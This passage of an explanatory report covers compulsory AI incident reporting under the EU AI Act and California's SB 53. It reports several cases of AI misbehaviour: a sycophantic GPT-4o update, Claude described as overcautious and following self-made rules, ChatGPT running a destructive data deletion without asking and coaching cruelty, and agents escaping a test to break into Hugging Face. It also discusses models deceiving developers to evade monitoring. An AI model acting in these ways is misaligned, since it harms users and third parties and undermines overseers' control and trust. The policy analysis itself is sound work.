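# Whether compulsory AI incident reports can reveal the harms that public probing misses

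## What public probing misses and why reports might help

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a regulator, a shared database or the public about harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. Voluntary initiatives currently do most of this reporting, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law, require certain AI companies to report certain events to a public authority. The case for these requirements starts from the claim that the unpaid testing members of the public already do finds a lot but misses whole classes of harm.

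### Public probing

Public probing is the unorganised testing of released chatbots by ordinary users and hobbyists who post what they find. Researchers had already studied similar testing of other algorithms. Shen, DeVos and colleagues gathered 15 cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) in which users noticed and investigated bad behaviour in systems they used every day. In one case, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only the researcher. Other users then tried the cropping on their own pictures, compared results and argued over explanations. Twitter, which had tested the feature for bias before launch, eventually promised to change it.

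Shen and colleagues divide such episodes into phases. Someone comes across a fault and tells others, who form theories and test them, and ideally the company then fixes the fault. Many episodes stop partway.

The best-documented chatbot example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. Many users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with everything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions support for outright delusions among the complaints. By 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

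OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got through. The update generally scored well on prepared test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched. The problem emerged only in real use, and OpenAI changed its mind based on usage and user feedback from that weekend as well as public posts.

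Public probing worked there because the fault was visible, people were willing to post it, and the product had been released. It stops working if any of these conditions is missing. A fault is easiest to share when a stranger can check it at a glance. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter e in a word and then stood by its answer. Users can post a fault like that without embarrassment. The public cannot probe a model that a company uses only internally.

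Public attention also depends on things other than the strength of the evidence. In one case that Shen and colleagues studied closely, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that did not advertise. The complaint led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of them successful. In another, hotel guests correctly found that Booking.com's formula would not let a score fall below 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone heard about it. Shen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Yelp complaint drew more attention because Yelp's users had a forum to talk in and their livelihoods at stake.

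Public posts about AI failures can be hard to interpret. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules") relays complaints from users who accused Anthropic's chatbot Claude of sabotaging their work, some with logs attached. Anthropic denied any intent to do so and attributed part of the behaviour to overcaution, in which the model clings to rules it has formed for itself during a long task. It also confirmed that it had deliberately limited some research capabilities in one version, so users may have been unable to tell a deliberate restriction from an accident. Several users had questioned Claude about its conduct and taken its apology as a confession, but Drew Breunig, a software founder, pointed out that the apology proves nothing because the model almost always apologises after a session that went badly. Posts like these can establish that something went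 wrong, but finding out why usually takes records that only the company has.

### Four kinds of missed harm

Several of the examples below come from inside OpenAI. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described what turned up when the company ran reasoning models over past ChatGPT conversations, looking for exchanges in which the user's mood worsened and asking whether ChatGPT had contributed. Public probing tends to miss harm of four kinds:

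- Private harm is known only to the user, as when someone asks a chatbot about a painful situation, grows more discouraged with every reply, and tells nobody.
- Hazardous harm is unsafe to publish: a tester who gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children cannot post the proof, because sharing it is a crime.
- Cumulative harm is visible only across many users, as when chatbots sent one person after another to journalists for help with locked accounts and faulty phones, and the pattern emerged only because a newsroom had dozens of the resulting emails.
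- Third-party harm falls on people or organisations outside the conversation, such as the person on the receiving end of a plea for a gift card that ChatGPT had polished for its user.

These groups overlap, and one event can belong to several of them. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested step-by-step, increasingly harsh tactics. Only the user saw the conversation, so the harm was private, and the girl was a third party. If the same model gave similar advice to thousands of people, the harm would also be cumulative.

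Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*, which retells a story from the technology site 404 Media, describes misdirected emails sent to a newsroom. The emails added up, and the burden fell on the newsroom, a third party. Each sender knew only that a chatbot had suggested writing to a reporter, which is odd but not worth posting about. When the Tom's Guide writer tried similar requests, ChatGPT gave sensible troubleshooting advice and never mentioned journalists. A one-off test by an outsider can easily miss a fault that appears in a small share of conversations.

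In the GPT-4o episode, too, the public may have caught only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, and the public caught the flattery that was crude enough to make a funny screenshot. If the update also led someone to make a bad decision, that person may be the only one who could report it, and may not have noticed.

Hazardous findings do sometimes become public. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the forms and inboxes through which people can report faults in AI systems. In *FLARE-AI*, they observe that many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) are posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, which they attribute partly to confusion over where to send them. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on child abuse material. Careful people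 may therefore keep hazardous findings to themselves while others post theirs.

### Incident, near miss and flaw

Reporting rules depend on whether harm has already happened. The standard vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

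An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and it covers the same list of harms. Near misses, events that could have ended in harm but did not, count as hazards. A serious incident is one that causes more severe harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

The notes to these definitions broaden them considerably. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. Misuse counts as use, and the phrase "series of events" is included so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. On paper, then, the OECD's wording covers private, cumulative and third-party harm, and its hazard category covers dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused.

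The OECD paper's terms, which range from hazard to disaster, describe events and circumstances. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for the defect itself, meaning conditions or behaviours in a system that let it breach an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. "Flaw" is the broadest of the terms because it applies whether or not anyone was hurt. A flaw is also repeatable, since the same conditions can bring it out again.

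One of Sheahan's cases shows how a flaw, an incident and a near miss differ. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether to delete entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for clarification or providing a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. ChatGPT's tendency to choose the destructive reading of an ambiguous request is a flaw. The loss is an incident if lost spreadsheet data counts as harm to property, which is debatable. If the user had read the code first and decided not to run it, the case would have been a near miss.

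Which of these terms a law uses determines what a company must report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act defines its reportable "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, while SB 53's "critical safety incident" also covers one form of deception by a model, even if it hurt no one. They also ask whether one failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many, a question with no agreed answer. The answer matters greatly for cumulative harm, because each occurrence alone may be too slight to report.

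The public mostly posts flaws in AI systems. A video of a chatbot miscounting letters, for example, shows a defect that anyone can try to reproduce, but no injury. Where the law ties compulsory reports to actual harm, they cover different facts, so the two sources would overlap less than one might expect even if both worked perfectly.

### The argument for compulsory reports

Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but they do not overcome the limits of probing. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor as drawing its entries from reputable news outlets, with open submissions planned for later. Harms that never reached a journalist are therefore missing, which is why there is interest in reports from the companies themselves. Writers on AI governance generally favour incident reporting, according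 to the literature review in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), though the designs they propose differ and sometimes conflict.

Set out as premises, the argument is that compulsory reports will reveal harms that public probing misses because:

1. the company knows of the harm, including harm the public cannot see;
2. the law covers it;
3. the company files a truthful report in time;
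4. the recipient acts on the report or publishes it.

Reports help with a harm only if all four conditions hold for it. A company that knows of something outside the legal definition need not file. A late report reaches the authority after the harm has spread, and an evasive one misleads it. A report that the agency leaves in its inbox protects nobody. If, for illustration, each condition held independently for four harms in five, reports would reveal about 41 per cent of the harms (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

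The conditions also affect one another. A company that must report whatever it finds has some reason to look less hard, so a wider legal definition could leave it knowing less.

The evidence that companies see more than the public is fairly good. Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and that users seemed unable to notice some of the faults. Grouping the faults also recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the text of conversations alone. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the conversations. The company is describing its own method on examples it chose, but its access to conversations is real and directly relevant to private and cumulative harm.

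Legal coverage is thinner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries such as Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the EU or the United States as rule-makers in their own right. Of its 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 record that no rule exists. Australia has 45 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting.

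*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes public funding or other support for independent databases, so that they can check the accuracy of industry reports. It also proposes filing deadlines that range from 24 hours for the most serious incidents to 15 days for the least serious.

Official designs most easily neglect what happens after a report is filed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades a reporting system on five criteria: whether an official channel exists, whether the law requires reporting, whether near misses count, whether institutions share what they receive or notify the public, and whether official records of specific incidents have appeared since 2024. The last two concern the fourth condition. None of the five covers whether companies notice harms, so a country could meet them all while its companies file nothing because they have noticed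 nothing.

The sections that follow test each kind of harm against the four conditions, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents harmed outside organisations.

### Where the company does not know

The main objection is that the first condition may well not hold for some harms. A duty to report adds nothing if the company doesn't know about the harm. Sidhu and colleagues think that providers (the firms that build AI systems) and deployers (the firms that use them in their own work) may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding these depends entirely on the people affected coming forward. The signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud hosts, partner firms and the makers of apps built on the model, so no single firm sees them all.

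They cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them. The figure is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns failures in running a cloud service rather than harm to a user's health or a stranger's bank account, and a human who reports a failure may be the firm's own engineer. It does show that automated monitoring leaves large gaps even where a firm has a strong commercial reason to close them.

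The GPT-4o update is a better example. On the day it went out, OpenAI had found no harm and knew only that a few testers were uneasy, so a law requiring it to report known harms would have given it nothing to report. It knew of the harm by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished.

How much a company knows depends partly on how hard it looks. In OpenAI's trials, newer models were better at finding real faults in conversations without raising false alarms, and Sheahan expects further gains as models improve. This weakens the objection somewhat, because a company that can search millions of conversations can less easily claim not to know what is in them.

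But the search also misses some harms. It covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations. It looks for a worsening mood, but users in the trial liked the sycophantic update of April 2025, so it might miss someone who enjoys being flattered into a delusion. It found the gift-card message only because the user sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, and it would probably have missed a swindler who sounded cheerful. The conversation log also doesn't show whether the other person paid.

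Information about harms like that one has to come from outside the company, from the person who was hurt or a researcher who looked for the harm. A reporting duty can still help, but only if the company must also accept these people's reports and pass them on.

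## What the EU AI Act requires companies to report

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants or form part of a regulated product such as a lift. Their providers must report to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the member state where the incident happened. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable models. Their providers must report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

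One company can owe both kinds of report. Since a 2026 amendment, companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report that system's incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents. The deadlines stay the same, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, for example, it would report incidents to the AI Office, while another company selling a hiring tool built on the same model would report to its national authority.

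### Why a chatbot is usually not high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act may already regulate it as a product, such as a medical device or a machine, or as a safety part of one. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, whose entries include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to an article in the National Law Review.

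The test depends on what the provider intends the system to do. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for general conversation, which fits neither annex. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* places chatbots among "limited risk" systems, whose providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Article 73 therefore does not cover harm to someone in a chatbot conversation at home, however severe. Article 55(1)(c) might, if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. Of the two duties, only this one could apply to most of the chatbot harms that public probing misses.

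Under Article 25, a firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for a listed use, such as ranking CVs, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the reporting duty. The firm knows what happened to its own applicants but not how the same model ranks applicants elsewhere.

The definition of a high-risk system is still changing. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used only for assistance, convenience or quality control, unless their failure could endanger people or property, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

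### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties rest on Article 3(49). Under that definition, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of duties that EU law imposes to safeguard fundamental rights;
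- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The most detailed interpretation of these words is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, but the Commission did not open a consultation on the draft until that September. As of July 2026, it had still not published a final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so any of the draft's interpretations could still change.

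The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission interprets the term broadly, and its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Nearly every chatbot flaw that users post about would count as an incident, so whether a company must report one depends mainly on whether it led to one of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

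The Commission's examples of serious harm to health include life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent physical impairment, a hospital stay, and medical treatment to prevent illness or impairment. Psychological disease counts if it interferes with significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. A user who became too delusional to work after weeks of talking to an AI system could qualify if the system helped cause the delusion. Most of the ChatGPT users whose mood worsened in the conversations Sheahan studied would fall well short of this threshold.

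Under limb (b), a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include physical infrastructure that operators must rebuild, contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. If an AI system blacked out a city and engineers restored power the next morning, limb (b) would not cover the blackout because it was reversible, though serious. Deaths during the blackout could still bring it under limb (a).

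The Commission's draft departs furthest from the Act's text on limb (c). The Act does not require the infringement of fundamental rights to be serious, but under the draft companies need report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them. Its examples of reportable infringements are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that shuts out people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background.

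The Commission's scale test leaves out some harms that public probing misses but may capture others. It excludes the case of one person whom a system refuses a loan because of their ethnicity. But such discrimination is also cumulative across applicants. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the system treated everyone else, but the provider or the bank could compare the outcomes. The draft is inconsistent about scale, because one of its own examples of indirect harm is a single person who loses a loan after a scoring error.

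The property criterion suits physical objects best. The Commission considers damage serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. It also considers cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the owner can restore the property. These tests fit digital losses awkwardly. The data that the spreadsheet user lost after running ChatGPT's code no longer served any purpose, but it had no purchase price from which to calculate 5 per cent. The section on property also doesn't discuss people who lose money to fraud, although a footnote makes monetary value relevant to seriousness in general.

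The criteria for environmental harm come from other EU laws and cover protected species and habitats, water and soil, how long the damage lasts, and whether it is reversible. This category has little relevance to chatbots.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026), a trainer in AI compliance, could not fit the event comfortably under any of the four outcomes. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights or serious property damage, so OpenAI may have reported more than the law required.

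Some writers think the threshold is too high. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase (2025), who favour mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, and Paeth and colleagues (2024), who argue that reports of minor incidents would help authorities detect harms that look trivial alone but become severe in aggregate. More reporting would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports, but this is a stronger objection to reporting every case individually than to reporting regular counts of similar cases.

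### Causation and the moment of awareness

The European Commission considers an incident to have led to a harm if the harm would not have happened as it did without the incident. A probable link is enough. The harm can also result from someone else's decision, as when a system analyzes a medical scan wrongly and a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis as a result. The Commission would count only harm that occurs when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way, and would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

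Chatbot providers could rely heavily on that last limit. Users have tried to get around chatbot safeguards for years, so a provider can hardly call such attempts unforeseeable, but it could still argue that a particular trick was. The draft gives no example showing where foreseeable misuse ends.

Several systems may also produce a harm together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming one system, one occurrence and one simple chain of causes. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without the sellers agreeing to raise them. The Commission's test can handle some cases like this, since more than one system can be a necessary cause of the same harm. It works less well if each program did exactly what its maker wanted. The paper calls for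 the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between systems, which would at least make clear that the pricing case involved an incident.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and a serious incident. It must report no later than 15 days after it or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the duty to report immediately starts as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a causal link.

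Suppose an ambulance service's software ranks an emergency call too low and the caller dies. The service suspects the software on 10 March and tells its provider on 14 March. The ten-day limit for reporting deaths expires on 20 March if it runs from the service's awareness, or on 24 March if it runs from the provider's. The Act's words "where applicable" do not settle which date governs.

A provider that knows of a death can also argue that it is not aware of a serious incident until it has investigated whether its system contributed, because the definition includes the causal link. The rule on suspicion weakens this argument for deaths, but a company that avoids investigating may never suspect a link. The draft guidance repeats the word "aware" without defining it.

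Providers learn much of what they know about incidents from deployers. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law could interrupt AI agents, proposes that the provider and the authority receive the report at the same time. Authorities would then get an account of the event without waiting for the provider.

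The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so they have no duty to report injuries to anyone. The provider learns of their injuries only through its own monitoring, a complaint or a lawsuit.

### Deadlines for systems and for models

Article 55(1)(c) sets no number of days. It requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The actual numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that the Commission published in July 2025. Its Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. The law firm group behind act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines, which largely match those of Article 73:

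| Type of harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

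A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The European Commission's examples of these interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Article 73(3) joins widespread infringements and serious incidents with an "or", so one could read it as requiring companies to report either. The Commission rejects that reading in its draft and requires the event to be a serious incident as well. The broader reading would have suited cumulative harm much better, since a likely harm to a collective interest would be enough.

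Under either scheme the first report can be incomplete. Article 73 then requires the provider to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission counts software updates and changes to log files among such alterations. A company that wanted to roll back a high-risk system as quickly as OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update would probably have to tell the authorities first. The authority must notify the Commission of the incident immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified itself.

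Article 73 also requires less where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. For medical devices, and for Annex III providers who already report under equivalent rules, it covers only infringements of fundamental rights. Software that reads medical scans is often a medical device, so the Commission's leading example of indirect harm may not require a report under Article 73. It should be reported to the medical device authorities instead. The draft's examples of what Article 73 still covers include an electricity system that cuts power to poor districts because it relies on a stand-in for household income. Cars and aircraft are outside Article 73 because they have their own rules.

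### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's five-day category is its most useful addition. According to act legal, it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned in training. If only Article 3(49) applied, a company could argue that it did not have to report stolen weights, because the theft may not yet have injured anyone, damaged anything or infringed anyone's rights.

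After the initial report, a company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in different jurisdictions, lists the required contents: the start and end dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done or plans to do, what it recommends to the AI Office, a root cause analysis, and any patterns that its monitoring has found. These details would give the AI Office much of what a social media screenshot lacks, above all the cause and the wider pattern. The company must keep its records for five years.

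The survey also says that downstream providers, users and other third parties must report serious incidents to the company or the AI Office, but a voluntary code cannot impose that duty on anyone who has not signed it. At most, signatories can make it easy for outsiders to report.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that does not sign must still demonstrate by other means that it complies with Article 55, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains in a comparison of emergency rules. Accounts differ on how much protection signatories get. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the Code as giving a presumption of conformity with the Act, while Mondaq's article cautions that following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance. The Commission's draft guidance says only that the Code "facilitates demonstrating compliance".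 A signatory that met the Code's deadlines would have a good defence, and a company outside the Code could dispute whether "without undue delay" means five days or fifteen.

Signatories also accept that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this removes one reason to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold, and he connects it with OpenAI's decision to report the wiki. He also notes that the Code takes near misses into account, although the Act never mentions them. Under the Code, a company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after a near miss. Commitment 9 does not cover near misses, so the AI Office might not learn of one through an incident report.

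### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the Act just before most of its high-risk rules were due to begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026.

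The Omnibus's effect on Article 73 is less clear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date and describes the Omnibus as deferring the high-risk requirements of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article still gives the August 2026 date. If the deferral doesn't cover Article 73, the reporting duty is already in force.

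But Article 6, the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, is also in Chapter III. If the delay extends to Article 6, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and Article 73 has nothing to apply to. Cuatrecasas describes the new dates as those for high-risk systems themselves, which fits this reading better. The deployer's duty to notify the provider, in Article 26, is in Chapter III too. A company that did not report an incident today would therefore have a reasonable legal argument, and authorities should not expect many Article 73 reports before the end of 2027.

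Even then the duty will not cover every high-risk system. Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have some incentive to release systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

When the high-risk duties apply, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

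Article 55, which sets out the duty on model providers, has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. During the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

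The AI Office used the new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. In one set, on safety and security, it asked companies how they monitor their models after release, among other things. The answers could show whether companies are looking for incidents.

In most cases, a fine is still some way off. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Next Web, a technology news site, counted 36 people in the unit that holds the new powers. A unit of that size can pursue a few large companies but would struggle to investigate many minor reports, which gives the Commission a practical reason to keep the reporting threshold high.

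### Systems, models and internal use

Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents involving models, but Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-4o, while a system is what people use, such as ChatGPT. A company could argue from the literal text that a model on its own cannot have a serious incident. A court would have good reason to reject that reading because it would deprive Article 55(1)(c) of much of its effect.

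In its draft guidance, the European Commission acknowledges the mismatch and refers model providers to Commitment 9 of the Code and to separate Commission guidelines on how it applies the term to them. This works for companies that accept the Commission's approach. But neither document can change the Act, and a company contesting a fine could ask the EU's courts to decide what the definition means for a model.

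It is harder to settle whether the Act covers systems and models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot probe. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The case for covering systems is fairly strong. The Act applies to providers who put a system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. It also applies to deployers located in the EU, and to companies elsewhere whose systems produce output used in the EU.

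Models are more difficult because the Act's duties on them depend on whether a company has placed the model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a company as having done so when it builds its own model into a product it sells. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps engineers write research code might qualify. The exception becomes harder to justify once the model's actions affect someone outside the company.

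However, Article 2(6) exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. AI companies could argue that much of their internal use falls under one of these exemptions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

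OpenAI's agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI could hardly claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, was exempt as pre-market research. If the agents had run only on the unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the whole event was testing, which is exempt under Article 2(8).

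The Commission could answer that argument by noting that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers was clearly operating outside the laboratory. This answer is contestable because the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for trials that a company plans, and OpenAI had not planned this one. Arnold and Llerena conclude more broadly from the breach that the law needs better requirements for sharing information about such events.

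## What California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's rules about unreleased models. Its reporting duty applies to a company's most powerful models, released or not, and each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. However, SB 53 covers far fewer kinds of harm than the EU's definition of a serious incident.

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill by state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which would have made leading AI companies hire outside auditors and maintain the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and commissioned a group of academics to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 on that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according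 to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### Which events count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Weights: someone accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
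3. Loss of control: the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft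 if a human did it.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form without a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The weights and loss-of-control categories therefore require a death or injury. The catastrophe category can cover purely financial harm, but only if the losses are enormous. The deception category is the only one that requires no harm.

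It is less clear how much harm the catastrophe category requires. If a model escaped its developer's control in a way that could have killed hundreds, but killed nobody and cost a hospital $5 million, one could argue that the risk had materialised. The company would reply that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes catastrophic risks as those that "would result in" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That wording slightly favours the company's reading.

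SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes all of the law's reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation. If a model broke out of a test and its actions injured someone, the company would have to report the loss of control. Even for deception, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a company might still have to report a model that unexpectedly falsified its logs during a test of its hacking skills.

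### Three invented events

California's SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that a frontier model's weights have been stolen unless the theft has led to death or injury. The July 2025 draft would have required a report even without such harm, but an amendment of 5 September added the condition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away.

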